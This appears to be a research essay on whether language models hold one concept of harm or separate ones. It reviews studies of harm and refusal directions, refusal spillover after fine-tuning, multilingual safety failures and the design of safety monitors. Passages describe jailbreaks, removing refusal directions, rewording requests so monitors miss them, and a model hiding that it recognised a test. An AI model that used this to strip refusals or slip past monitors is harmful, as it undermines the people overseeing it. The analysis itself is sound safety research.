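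If training on malware makes hateful answers more likely, the covariance in the equation will be positive for hate-speech prompts, but that restates the spillover without explaining it. Something in the model must connect the malware prompts to the hate-speech prompts, and it could be a shared concept, a persona or a common format.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) examines causes in more detail. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward for its own sake. A toy model in *Physics of RL* leads to a similar hypothesis, that reward-seeking needs more variety to dominate by the end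 of training if it is rarer at the start, but that enough variety can always make it dominate.

Neither work is about harm categories or unlearning, but the same logic could explain why the safety intervention damaged other categories so much more than the cybersecurity one did. An exception for one kind of cyberattack helps a model only on training prompts of that kind, while a general reluctance to refuse helps on all of them and has a greater advantage when the prompts are more varied. Researchers could check this by repeating the safety intervention with the same number of prompts, all about a single danger such as falls from a height. If the damage stayed mostly within physical safety, the variety of the original prompts would be the likely cause of the asymmetry. If it still reached cybersecurity and bias, physical safety would seem to be more central than cybersecurity to whatever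 the model uses to decide what to refuse.

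## Whether what spreads is a judgement of harm or a habit of refusing

When Mushtaq and colleagues trained Mistral to stop refusing requests about physical danger, most of its refusals of hacking requests disappeared too. The model may have stopped judging hacking requests to be harmful, or it may still have judged them harmful and answered anyway. The number of refusals would be the same either way. Refusal counts can also be crude. Arditi and colleagues, for example, counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". They also used a classifier to check whether the answer was harmful, but neither measure shows how the model judged the request.

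### What a refusal count cannot tell apart

Suppose a model judges whether a request is harmful and refuses if it is. Different harm categories could share the judgement, the refusal mechanism, both or neither. The table shows what would happen to hate-speech requests after an intervention that weakens both steps for malware requests.

*Illustration: effect on hate speech of weakening both steps for malware*

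| | Shared refusal mechanism | Separate refusal mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Shared judgement of harm | Fewer refusals; fewer requests judged harmful | Fewer refusals; fewer requests judged harmful |
| Separate judgements of harm | Fewer refusals; judgements unchanged | Refusals unchanged; judgements unchanged |

Refusals spill over in three of the four cells, so a researcher who counts only refusals can't tell those three apart. Asking the model whether each request is harmful identifies the lower-left cell, where a shared refusal mechanism produces the same spillover in refusals as a shared concept of harm would.

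The two upper cells are still hard to tell apart. If each category had its own refusal mechanism, malware refusals would weaken at both the judgement and refusal steps, while hate-speech refusals would weaken only at the judgement step. This could produce a spillover ratio below 1 and be mistaken for a shared core. A cleaner test would weaken the refusal of malware without changing the judgement that it is harmful. Hate-speech refusals would then weaken only if the two categories shared a refusal mechanism.

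An intervention that changes whether a model refuses, without changing what it judges harmful, cannot show whether that judgement is shared across harm categories. This is a problem for much of the evidence on spillover, because Mushtaq and colleagues trained models directly on refusals, and Kasliwal and colleagues chose which weights to edit by comparing refusal with compliance. If those changes did not affect the models' judgements of harm, the results show only how refusal is organised.

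### Two positions in the prompt

Zhao and colleagues provide the main evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. Chat templates add a few tokens after the user's instruction to mark where the reply should begin. When the researchers removed these tokens, models refused far fewer harmful instructions, which suggested that refusal often forms at those tokens. They therefore compared the activations at the last token of the instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt.

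At each position, the researchers located a cluster of harmful instructions the model had refused and a cluster of harmless ones it had accepted, then checked which cluster the model's mistakes lay closer to. At the end of the instruction, harmful requests the model had accepted lay closer to the harmful cluster, and harmless requests it had refused lay closer to the harmless one. At the end of the prompt, the pattern reversed, and the mistakes grouped by whether the model had refused. The researchers also checked neighbouring tokens, but only the last token of the instruction sorted both kinds of mistake by harmfulness in every model.

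Zhao and colleagues compute the harmfulness direction by subtracting the model's average activation on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones, both measured at the end of the instruction. They take the refusal direction from the end of the prompt. In Llama 2, they report a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two directions.

A low cosine between two directions is weaker evidence of two concepts than it appears. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) computed harm directions from the same prompts at the same layer in two ways, using either the activation at the last token or the highest value each coordinate reached anywhere in the prompt. Both directions separated harmful prompts from harmless ones well, but they were 73° apart, a cosine of about 0.29. Two directions can therefore differ greatly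 just because researchers read the activations differently, so the case for two concepts depends mainly on the effects of steering.

### Asking whether a cake could cause harm

Steering along either of Zhao and colleagues' directions makes a model refuse harmless instructions, so refusals can't show what each direction represents. The reply-inversion test avoids this problem by asking the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning that it could and "No" meaning that it couldn't. Without steering, the model answers "No" about a request to make a cake. Steering along the harmfulness direction changes the answer to "Certainly". If that direction only made the model more likely to refuse, it should make "No" even more likely.

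*Answers in the reply-inversion test, Zhao and colleagues*

| Request | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the harmfulness direction changes how the model judges a request, while the refusal direction triggers words of refusal. This explains why steering towards refusal makes the model deny that a bomb could cause harm.

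The cake test is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement of harm, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction doesn't. If the refusal direction pushes the model towards "No" whatever the question, that push could hide a rise in how harmful the model judges the cake to be. Replacing the answers with neutral labels, such as "A" and "B", would remove the problem.

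The effect also varies between models. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, repeated the test with new harm directions and reversed 33% of replies from Qwen2.5-14B. Steering at first reversed 23% of replies from Llama-3.1-8B, but in a rerun that compared the harm direction with random directions of equal strength, it reversed none and pushed replies towards "safe".

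### Judgement after refusal has failed

If judging harm and refusing are separate steps, a model could stop refusing and still register harm. Zhao and colleagues found this with some jailbreaks, which suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high. They used the harmfulness signal to build a detector, Latent Guard, which classifies a prompt by the cluster it falls in. On prompts that used persuasion to jailbreak Qwen2, Latent Guard was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained specifically to detect unsafe content. However, *HARC* (2026) reports that jailbreaks can also suppress the harmfulness signal, and proposes training that links the harmfulness and refusal directions.

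Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions and found that the harmfulness signal remained largely unchanged. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports a similar result for two general chat models and one code model. After fine-tuning on 300 harmful examples, attacks succeeded 97% to 98% of the time, but probes could still separate harmful from benign cybersecurity requests. The researchers trained new probes for each fine-tuned model, so the result shows that the information was still present, but not that the model used it in the same way as before.

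Removing refusal in other ways has much the same effect. Llorente-Saguer compared small chat models with public versions from which other developers had removed the refusal direction, and found that harm detection differed by at most 0.003 AUROC. Models also largely kept their ability to recognise harm when Orgad and colleagues pruned the weights they use to write harmful answers.

Mistral may therefore have still represented hacking requests as harmful after it stopped refusing them. Mushtaq and colleagues did not test this. If Mistral did still represent them as harmful, then the damage that spread from physical safety to hacking was to refusal, and it is not evidence that the two categories share a concept of harm.

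### How much each direction varies between categories

Zhao and colleagues also compared their harmfulness and refusal directions across risk categories, and found that the harmfulness direction varied more. This suggests that separate judgements of harm lead to refusal through a common mechanism, as in the lower-left cell of the table. It also fits Joad and colleagues' finding that steering along very different refusal directions has similar effects.

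Even a model with a single judgement of harm could produce different directions for malware and hate speech if the harmless prompts didn't match each category's topics, so the variation doesn't have to mean separate judgements.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that this arrangement could explain emergent misalignment, because fine-tuning might alter a superficial refusal signal that all domains share. Their suggestion fits the loss of refusals in Mistral better than it fits the malicious advice that models give after training on bad answers, because a version of GPT-4o without refusal training also gave such advice.

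### Harm registered but not refused in other languages

Translating a request is another way to separate judgement from refusal, because it keeps the harm roughly constant. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in languages that are common on the web, such as English and Chinese, but only 43.9% in languages that are rare there, such as Khmer and Yoruba. Qwen was the most extreme case, refusing 89.5% in English and 4.4% in Amharic.

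A model that answers a harmful prompt in Amharic may not recognise the harm, or it may recognise it and fail to refuse. To find out which, the researchers computed a harmfulness direction from ten common languages and scored prompts in the other languages by their position along it. In most languages, the score separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC above 0.85, and in many of these the model refused fewer than half of the harmful prompts. But harmful prompts in the rarer languages scored lower overall.

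Suppose a model refuses any prompt with a harm score above 6. In English, harmful prompts score about 8 and harmless ones about 2, so the model refuses correctly. In Amharic, they score 5 and 1. The scores still separate harmful from harmless prompts perfectly, but the model refuses almost nothing. The same could happen between categories. If privacy requests scored lower than bomb requests, a model could register both as harmful but refuse only the bomb requests, and the categories would look separate in a refusal matrix.

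Aziz and colleagues used the scores to correct refusals. Their method adds the harmfulness direction when a classifier flags a prompt as harmful and removes it otherwise. With 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each rare language, it raised the refusal rate from 43.9% to 67.2% for harmful prompts and from 9.9% to 12.7% for harmless ones.

In Gemma, 94% of the remaining failures occurred because the classifier missed the harm. In Qwen, however, 68% occurred after the classifier had flagged the prompt and the method had added the direction. Something other than a low harm score must therefore also have kept Qwen from refusing.

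Despite its name, the "harmfulness direction" may also mix harm with refusal. Aziz and colleagues computed it at the final token, a position that Zhao and colleagues associate with refusal, and chose the layer where removing it most reduced refusals. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports a sharper separation between the two signals in another multilingual model, whose middle layers detected harm across languages. The change in activations that accompanied refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction and was largest in later layers.

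The language study also shows where a general harm signal works poorly. The researchers tested their classifiers on IndoSafety, a set of harmful prompts that native speakers wrote or edited in Indonesian and related languages. In all three models, information hazards were the hardest risk area to detect. Most of the drop in performance came from privacy leakage, false or misleading information, and overreliance on chatbots. Direct malicious uses were easier to detect. Privacy was also the outlier among the harm directions that Pace and colleagues compared.

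### What a model uses when it refuses

Reblitz-Richardson examined the link between judgement and refusal by asking how much of a model's moral knowledge affects its refusals. The study compares moral with neutral text to find directions that represent moral content. It then uses pairs of requests with similar wording, such as a plan to embezzle an employer's money and a plan to manage it honestly. Copying activations from one request into the model's processing of the other changes both its tendency to refuse and its moral judgement. The next step is to copy only the part that lies along the $k$ main moral directions:

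$$R(k) = \frac{\text{change from copying } k \text{ moral directions}}{\text{change from copying the full activations}}$$

If $R(k)$ is 0.6, those directions reproduce 60% of the full effect.

*Share of the full effect that moral directions reproduce in OLMo-3-7B, Reblitz-Richardson*

| Directions copied | 1 | 3 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral judgement | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Refusal | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

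Adding more than three moral directions further affected judgement but not refusal. A single harm direction reproduced 0.33 of the effect on refusal, slightly more than all 16 moral directions combined. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that OLMo's refusals depend on harm and not on most of what the model has learned about right and wrong.

The harm direction leaves two-thirds of the effect on refusal unexplained, and some of that could come from wording. The refusal sample is also small, at 42 pairs. In a related comparison using three moral directions, the gap between judgement and refusal was 0.21, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.39. It would take about 140 pairs to tell whether the gap is real.

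The other models don't all behave like OLMo. In Llama-3.1-8B, moral directions reproduced 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgement at layer 12, so its refusals appear to depend on moral content broadly. At the same layer, OLMo's figures were 0.43 for refusal and 0.53 for judgement, a narrower gap than in the main experiment. Qwen2.5-7B's refusals depended on more than the single harm direction, but 19 pairs were too few to show how much more.

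Removing the refusal direction also had different effects on different models.

*Refusals of harmful requests and accuracy on moral questions (%), Reblitz-Richardson*

| Model | Refusals before | Refusals after | Moral accuracy before | Moral accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 57.5 | 0 | 75 | 79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 0 | 87.5 | 81.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90 | 47.5 | 75 | 60.4 |

In OLMo and Qwen, the edit eliminated refusals with little change in moral judgement, so lost refusals are a poor guide to lost judgement in those models. In Llama, the edit only halved refusals and clearly damaged judgement, whereas removing random directions left accuracy at about 75%. The two are therefore harder to separate in Llama. The models judged 48 moral scenarios, not whether the requests themselves were harmful, so this test measures a broader kind of judgement than the reply-inversion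 test does.

A reasoning model can base a refusal on a judgement of harm written in its reasoning. Reblitz-Richardson inserted arguments into the reasoning of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Arguments that a request was harmful made the model refuse all seven benign requests tested, and arguments that a request was innocent made it answer six of ten harmful ones. In such a model, refusals could spread between two categories because the same argument applies to both, even if the categories have different harm directions.

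### Whether the harm signal is only wording

A supporter of the surface-cue view can accept that refusal is separate and still deny that the other signal represents harm. Probes in *False Sense of Security* flagged most harmless versions of malicious prompts, so a signal that remains after a model stops refusing might just be a response to alarming phrases. Fine-tuning a model to comply would not train it to stop detecting those phrases.

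The language study is especially open to this objection. Its main set of harmful prompts came from AdvBench and two similar collections, and its harmless ones came from Alpaca. Machine translation into Amharic or Khmer changes the words but can preserve the differences in topic and sentence form. Aziz and colleagues note that the harms their classifiers handled worst have less direct wording than requests about weapons or crime. The study's high scores therefore show that some difference between the two sets survives translation, but they don't measure how much of it is harm.

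Alarming words alone are a weaker explanation for Zhao and colleagues' clusters. Harmless requests that a model refuses often contain such words, yet the model's representations of them at the end of the instruction lay closer to those of other harmless requests. A signal that tracked only alarming words should have placed them with the harmful ones. The test of Llorente-Saguer's detector also included XSTest's harmless questions that sound alarming, and it removed final punctuation that could have given the answer away. The detector still caught about 80% of harmful prompts while flagging 1% of harmless ones. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports that removing trigger words from harmful prompts changed neither the refusal rate nor the harm score.

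The reply-inversion test avoids one form of the objection because it changes only the activations and keeps the request for a cake the same. The harmfulness direction could still represent something like alarming language, which then leads the model to answer "Certainly". But Park and colleagues built their category residuals from matched pairs that shared much of their wording, and those residuals changed answers to the same question.

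There is reasonable evidence that at least some models have a harm signal partly independent of both wording and refusal, but it doesn't show that the categories share that signal. To test this, researchers could repeat the unlearning of cybersecurity and safety refusals, then ask the altered models, using neutral answer labels, whether requests in all seven domains are harmful. If the models refused less but still judged the requests harmful, the spillover would be a change in the habit of refusing. If they also became less likely to judge requests harmful, and this happened together across domains, the experiment would favour a shared concept of harm.

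## What each reading means for targeted oversight

Overseers, such as a developer's safety team, an outside auditor or a regulator, usually have to act before anyone has run such an experiment. They can't check every kind of harm equally, so they concentrate their reviewers, tests and monitors (classifiers that flag dangerous requests as a model runs) on selected categories. How well this targeted oversight works depends on how much they can infer about the other categories from a result in one.

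### Where to spend a limited budget

If harmlessness is one concept, an overseer can pick the category that is easiest to test well and test it thoroughly. Malware is a good candidate, because a tester can check whether malicious code runs, while reviewers may disagree about whether a joke is hateful. A good result on malware would then be reassuring about hate speech. The drawback is that an update that breaks the shared mechanism can cause failures in every category. A sudden rise in malware failures is therefore also a warning about biological weapons, and the overseer should retest everything.

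Under the shared-core view, a test is less informative about categories less closely related to the one tested. Overseers can learn something about fraud from a test on cybercrime, less about hate speech, and perhaps very little about an outlying category such as privacy. It therefore makes sense to test one category from each cluster of related harms before testing a second from the same cluster. The most severe harms need separate tests, since partial protection against a biological weapon isn't good enough. Overseers should also check repairs in each category, because examples from the affected domains only partly restored the refusals that Mistral and Qwen had lost.

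Under the surface-cue view, coverage depends on phrasing, so testing new topics in the same sentence pattern mostly repeats the old test. Tests have to vary the phrasing of requests as well as their topic, which need not take more prompts. Suppose an overseer has 880 prompts for CatQA's 11 categories, or 80 per category. If all of them are commands, the results can't show the effect of phrasing. Dividing each category's 80 prompts equally among eight grammatical forms keeps 80 per category and also provides 110 per form. But each combination of category and form gets only ten prompts, too few to measure a problem confined to, say, hate speech requests phrased as questions. This design is still the safest default for an overseer who doesn't know which view is right.

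### How much one category reveals about another

A simple calculation shows how quickly the value of indirect evidence falls. Let $X$ be a model's failure rate on malware and $Y$ its failure rate on hate speech, and suppose that the two have correlation $r$ across many models. The best straight-line prediction of $Y$ from $X$ is

$$\hat{Y} = \mu_Y + r\,\frac{\sigma_Y}{\sigma_X}\,(X - \mu_X)$$

where $\mu$ stands for an average and $\sigma$ for a standard deviation. The variance that remains after this prediction is

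$$\operatorname{Var}(Y - \hat{Y}) = (1 - r^2)\,\sigma_Y^2$$

If the correlation between the malware and hate-speech rates is $r = 0.9$, knowing the malware rate exactly leaves 19% of the variance in the hate-speech rate unexplained. At $r = 0.5$, it leaves 75% unexplained.

Suppose malware failure rates average 12% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and hate-speech failure rates average 10% with a standard deviation of 4. A new model fails on 22% of malware requests. If the two rates correlate at $r = 0.9$, its predicted hate-speech failure rate is 17.2%, with a typical error of 1.7 points. At $r = 0.5$, the prediction is 14% with a typical error of 3.5 points, only slightly below the 4-point error without any malware test.

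The calculation assumes that the relationship is linear, that the new model resembles those used to estimate the averages and the correlation, and that predictions are equally uncertain at every malware rate. It also assumes that the overseer knows the malware rate exactly. At a rate of 12%, a test with 100 prompts has a sampling error of about 3.2 percentage points. This error lowers the effective correlation from 0.9 to about 0.75 and leaves 43% of the variance unexplained instead of 19%.

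Testing more categories helps, but only up to a point. If every pair of categories has the same correlation, knowing the rates in $k$ of them exactly leaves this share of the variance in another:

$$1 - \frac{k\,r^2}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

With $r = 0.5$, exact results for ten of CatQA's categories still leave 55% of the variance in the eleventh unexplained. Testing more categories can't reduce that share below $1 - r$, or 50%. This matches the shared-core view, in which part of each category's failure rate is specific to that category and tests of other categories can't reveal it. With $r = 0.9$, ten categories leave only 11% unexplained.

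Estimating $r$ requires failure rates from many models, but most spillover experiments alter only a few. A high correlation wouldn't prove that models have one concept of harm, because a developer that invests heavily in safety will probably do better in every category. It also wouldn't guarantee that categories fail together after a model changes. In one experiment, Mistral lost nine-tenths of its cybersecurity refusals but none of its privacy refusals.

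### When safeguards miss the same requests

Correlation also matters when several safeguards protect against the same harm. If two monitors miss a share $p_1$ and $p_2$ of dangerous requests, the share that both miss is

$$p_1 p_2 + \phi \sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where $\phi$ is the correlation between their misses. Developers who multiply the two miss rates together are assuming that $\phi$ is zero.

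Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often pairs of checks on AI agents' actions both missed an action they should have blocked, in a setting where nobody was trying to evade them. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of such actions. If their misses were independent, both would miss 1.1%, but both missed 5.2%, which corresponds to a $\phi$ of about 0.43. A set of fixed text-matching rules missed 13.4% on its own, more than either judge, but the rules and a judge together missed only 1.3%. A weaker check can therefore add more protection than a stronger one if it works differently. However, the rules missed over half of the dangerous actions in a collection from a field they were not written for.

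Shared misses don't prove that two judges use the same concept or cues, because some actions are hard to classify. Yang could attribute from 32% to 62% of the judges' overlap to difficulty, depending on the method.

The first safeguard in most systems is the model's own refusal, so a monitor matters most on requests the model would answer. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested monitors on those requests. The study put each of 647 harmful requests from three public collections into three wordings. Two judge models and two human annotators checked that the wordings had the same intent. Karne drew eight responses to each version from Gemma-4-31B, a Google chat model, and counted a request as answered if at least one response complied. Gemma answered between 12 and 340 of the 647 requests, depending on the wording.

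The seven monitors were four text classifiers, two activation probes and Latent Guard, which Zhao and colleagues built from the harmfulness signal. Karne set each to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary prompts. In the wording that Gemma answered most often, every monitor caught refused requests more often than answered ones. The best monitor, an OpenAI model that applies a written policy, flagged 63% of refused requests and 55% of answered ones. Llama Guard 3 flagged 26% of refused requests and 4% of answered ones. The probes and Latent Guard flagged about two-thirds of refused requests but less than a quarter of answered ones. Most of the monitors had an AUROC above 0.85, so this standard score did not show how many answered requests they missed.

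One possible explanation is that Gemma answers requests in the milder categories, while the monitors flag requests in the more serious ones. To check this, Karne divided the monitors' flag rate for refused requests by their flag rate for answered requests within each category.

*Results by harm category in the wording that Gemma answered most often, four text classifiers combined, Karne*

| Category | Requests | Answered by Gemma (%) | Flag rate on refused requests ÷ flag rate on answered ones |
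|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and weapons | 122 | 52 | 1.84 |
| Cyber | 37 | 57 | 1.18 |
| Illegal goods and drugs | 91 | 42 | 1.27 |
| Fraud and non-violent crime | 121 | 69 | 1.27 |
| Hate and harassment | 130 | 50 | 1.78 |
| Sexual content | 46 | 37 | 1.54 |
| Misinformation | 79 | 51 | 1.88 |
| Other | 21 | 57 | 1.13 |
| All | 647 | 53 | 1.56 |

The ratio is above 1 in every category, so differences in severity between categories can't fully explain it, though severity also varies within them. The ranking of categories is less certain because the cyber figure comes from only 37 requests, and one of the four classifiers had a ratio below 1 for cyber. Using a separate monitor for each category would not automatically fix a weakness that appears in all of them.

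Karne attributes the weakness to wording, which affected both Gemma's own harm signal and the monitors' scores. The study measured how activations in one monitor, Qwen3Guard, shifted between two wordings of the same harmless requests. Adding this shift to the monitor's activations on harmful requests that Gemma had answered raised the share flagged from 26% to 96%, while a random shift of the same size had no effect. Since the shift came from harmless text, this is good evidence that at least one monitor relies on a surface cue. The experiment doesn't show how much of the missed harm a better monitor could have detected. Some requests may be ambiguous when read alone, and the judges who confirmed their intent could compare them with the original version.

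Combining monitors helped little. Of the 344 requests that Gemma refused in the bluntest wording but answered in another, the best single monitor missed 153. The best pair missed 108 if either monitor could raise an alarm, but it flagged 1.8% of ordinary prompts. When Karne let the best single monitor flag ordinary prompts at that rate, it missed 116. With the false-alarm rate held at 1%, no pair that worked this way beat the best single monitor, and all seven monitors together missed 184. Fifteen of the 21 possible pairs missed the same requests more often than chance would predict.

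Retraining the monitor worked better. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 of the harmful requests and tested it on the rest. After training on the requests in their original wording, it caught 42% of answered requests, up from 24%. Training on all three wordings raised this to 98%, but the monitor then flagged 16% of harmless requests in one of the wordings, apparently because that wording had appeared only in harmful training examples. Adding harmless requests in all three wordings cut those false alarms to 1.1%, and the monitor still caught 89% of answered requests.

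This supports the advice to vary wording as well as topic in both harmless and harmful examples. But the retrained monitor wrongly flagged 9% of XSTest's harmless but alarming questions, up from 0.4%. Karne also held out individual requests, not whole categories, so the result doesn't show that the monitor would detect a new kind of harm.

### Side effects of fixing one problem

Overseers can also try to correct a weakness in one category by changing the model, but such changes are hard to confine. Even the circuit-restricted edits of Kasliwal and colleagues raised refusals in every group of harms. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) measured side effects across a wider range of behaviour. They applied five steering methods to three chat models, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each intervention aimed to suppress refusals, reduce one of two kinds of false statement,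 or reduce either explicit or implicit bias. They then tested each steered model on 18 datasets covering nine aspects of safety and ability, including flattery, moral judgement, political views and reasoning.

They summarise the side effects as

$$\text{Entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}\left(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\right)^2}$$

where $y_d$ is the score on dataset $d$ and the sum covers the $n$ datasets outside the target. If three scores change by −12, +3 and 0 points, entanglement is $\sqrt{(144 + 9 + 0)/3}$, or about 7.1 points. Squaring removes the signs, so the measure treats an improvement and a loss of the same size alike. An overseer would need the separate scores to tell transfer from interference.

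Social behaviours, such as flattering users or prolonging conversations, worsened most, with losses of up to 76%, while reasoning hardly changed. Suppressing refusals lowered scores on everyday moral questions by as much as 26%, but the effect depended on the model. Llama became much worse on moral questions and explicit bias, while Qwen barely changed on either. Steering against false statements moved Gemma's political views to the left and Llama's to the right.

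The method also mattered. Two methods that reduced unsupported claims in Llama had opposite effects on how often it contradicted a text it was given. Siu and colleagues suggest several reasons but did not test them. Principal component analysis may pick up differences between prompts that are unrelated to the target. Some methods alter every token and others only the last few. Models may also store unrelated features in overlapping directions, and each model may arrange them differently.

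The results are only indirect evidence about harm categories, because flattery and political views are not kinds of harmful request. They are more directly useful for oversight, because they show that a transfer matrix from one model and one method may be a poor guide to another model or method. An overseer should rerun the tests in every category after each intervention.

Steering only when a detector finds a relevant prompt reduced the side effects of suppressing refusals without making the intervention less effective. It worked less well for bias, because the bias prompts looked so much like ordinary ones that the detector often triggered on those too.

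### How developers divide their monitoring

In 2026, leading developers run separate monitors for a few severe harms. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists classifiers for cybersecurity, biology, the development of frontier language models, and distillation, here meaning attempts to extract a model's internal reasoning. For Claude Opus 5.5, the system sends flagged biology requests to the less capable Opus 5, sends flagged cybersecurity requests to the older Opus 4.8, and blocks distillation attempts. Anthropic also tests its classifiers by category. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system for finding weaknesses in its biological weapons classifiers, which the company compared with the results of its public bug bounties between April and September 2026.

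Broad monitors catch many innocent requests. Anthropic calls the safeguards on another model, Claude Fable 5, "intentionally broad". Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that retuning the biology classifier in August 2026 cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that, after complaints from developers, some users could also expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. These figures alone can't show whether the classifiers now miss more dangerous requests.

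Cybersecurity is especially difficult because requests for help with an attack closely resemble requests for help with defence, and both resemble ordinary programming, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) explain in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Their work at Google DeepMind informed the activation probes that now monitor Gemini for cyber misuse. When Anthropic listed the categories with its lowest false-positive rates in September 2026, cybersecurity was the only one of the four it left out.

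The selected probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts and 6.7% of harmless security questions, and it missed 8.6% of short attack prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model used as a monitor, missed the same share of attacks and wrongly flagged 14.1% of the security questions, at over 10,000 times the cost. The cheapest accurate arrangement combined the two. It accepted the probe's verdict when the score was clearly high or low and passed the uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to the language model. This produced fewer errors than the language model alone at about a fiftieth of the cost.

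Probes are less reliable on inputs unlike their training data. On one kind of input that Kramár and colleagues had left out of training, a simple probe missed 99% of attacks, while the selected design missed 3%. The new designs didn't greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them.

Monitors that use activations are becoming more important because a model's written reasoning may reveal less of what it is doing. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic already uses monitors based on its interpretability tools, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) also describes many monitoring techniques as new, with effects and limits that are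 poorly understood.

### Category-specific or general monitors

Extra probes take very little computing power once a model is running, so an overseer could run one for every category. Expert labour is the larger expense. Cybersecurity specialists chose and labelled the short attack prompts and harmless security questions for the Gemini probes, and a monitor for biological weapons or child abuse would need different specialists.

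False alarms also add up. If each of 11 monitors wrongly flags 1% of ordinary requests, and their errors are independent, together they flag $1 - 0.99^{11}$, or 10.5%. To keep the total at 1%, each monitor could flag only about 0.09%, so it would miss more harm. The total is lower if the monitors tend to flag the same ordinary requests.

Even one monitor with a low error rate can overwhelm reviewers when attacks are rare. If 100 in a million requests were cyberattacks, a monitor with the selected Gemini probe's error rates would catch about 91 of them and flag about 7,000 harmless requests, so only 1.3% of its alarms would be real. Kramár and colleagues accounted for this when setting the threshold by giving false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of missed attacks.

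A general monitor needs no list of categories and has a single limit on false alarms, but it applies one threshold to every harm, and a threshold suited to bomb requests may miss many privacy violations. With separate monitors, a developer can accept more false alarms for biological weapons than for insults and respond to each differently. This is a strong reason to give the most severe harms their own monitors, whichever view of harmlessness is right.

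Category-specific monitors are weakest against harms that nobody anticipated. A probe trained to detect cyberattacks, for example, is unlikely to flag a new kind of financial manipulation. If harmlessness is one concept, a general monitor should detect the new harm. If harm categories share only a common core, the monitor may detect the new harm if it shares enough of that core. If the monitor depends on familiar phrasing, it will probably miss the new harm. Developers can estimate which case applies by training a general monitor on all categories but one, testing it on the omitted category in several wordings, and repeating this for each category.

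Tools that describe a model's activations in words may eventually help with unforeseen harms, because no one has to specify a harm category in advance. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to turn an activation into text and another to reconstruct the activation from that text. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model recognised that it was being tested but didn't say so. However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true explanations, so a plausible description could still be wrong.

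Human review of a random sample is the only check that doesn't share the monitors' blind spots, but it is inefficient for rare harms. If one conversation in 10,000 involves an unforeseen harm, reviewing 1,000 at random has less than a 10% chance of finding one, and reaching a 95% chance takes reviewing about 30,000. Reviewers can improve these odds by sampling only conversations where the model answered and no monitor flagged a problem, and by sampling more heavily from subjects and phrasings that existing tests cover poorly.
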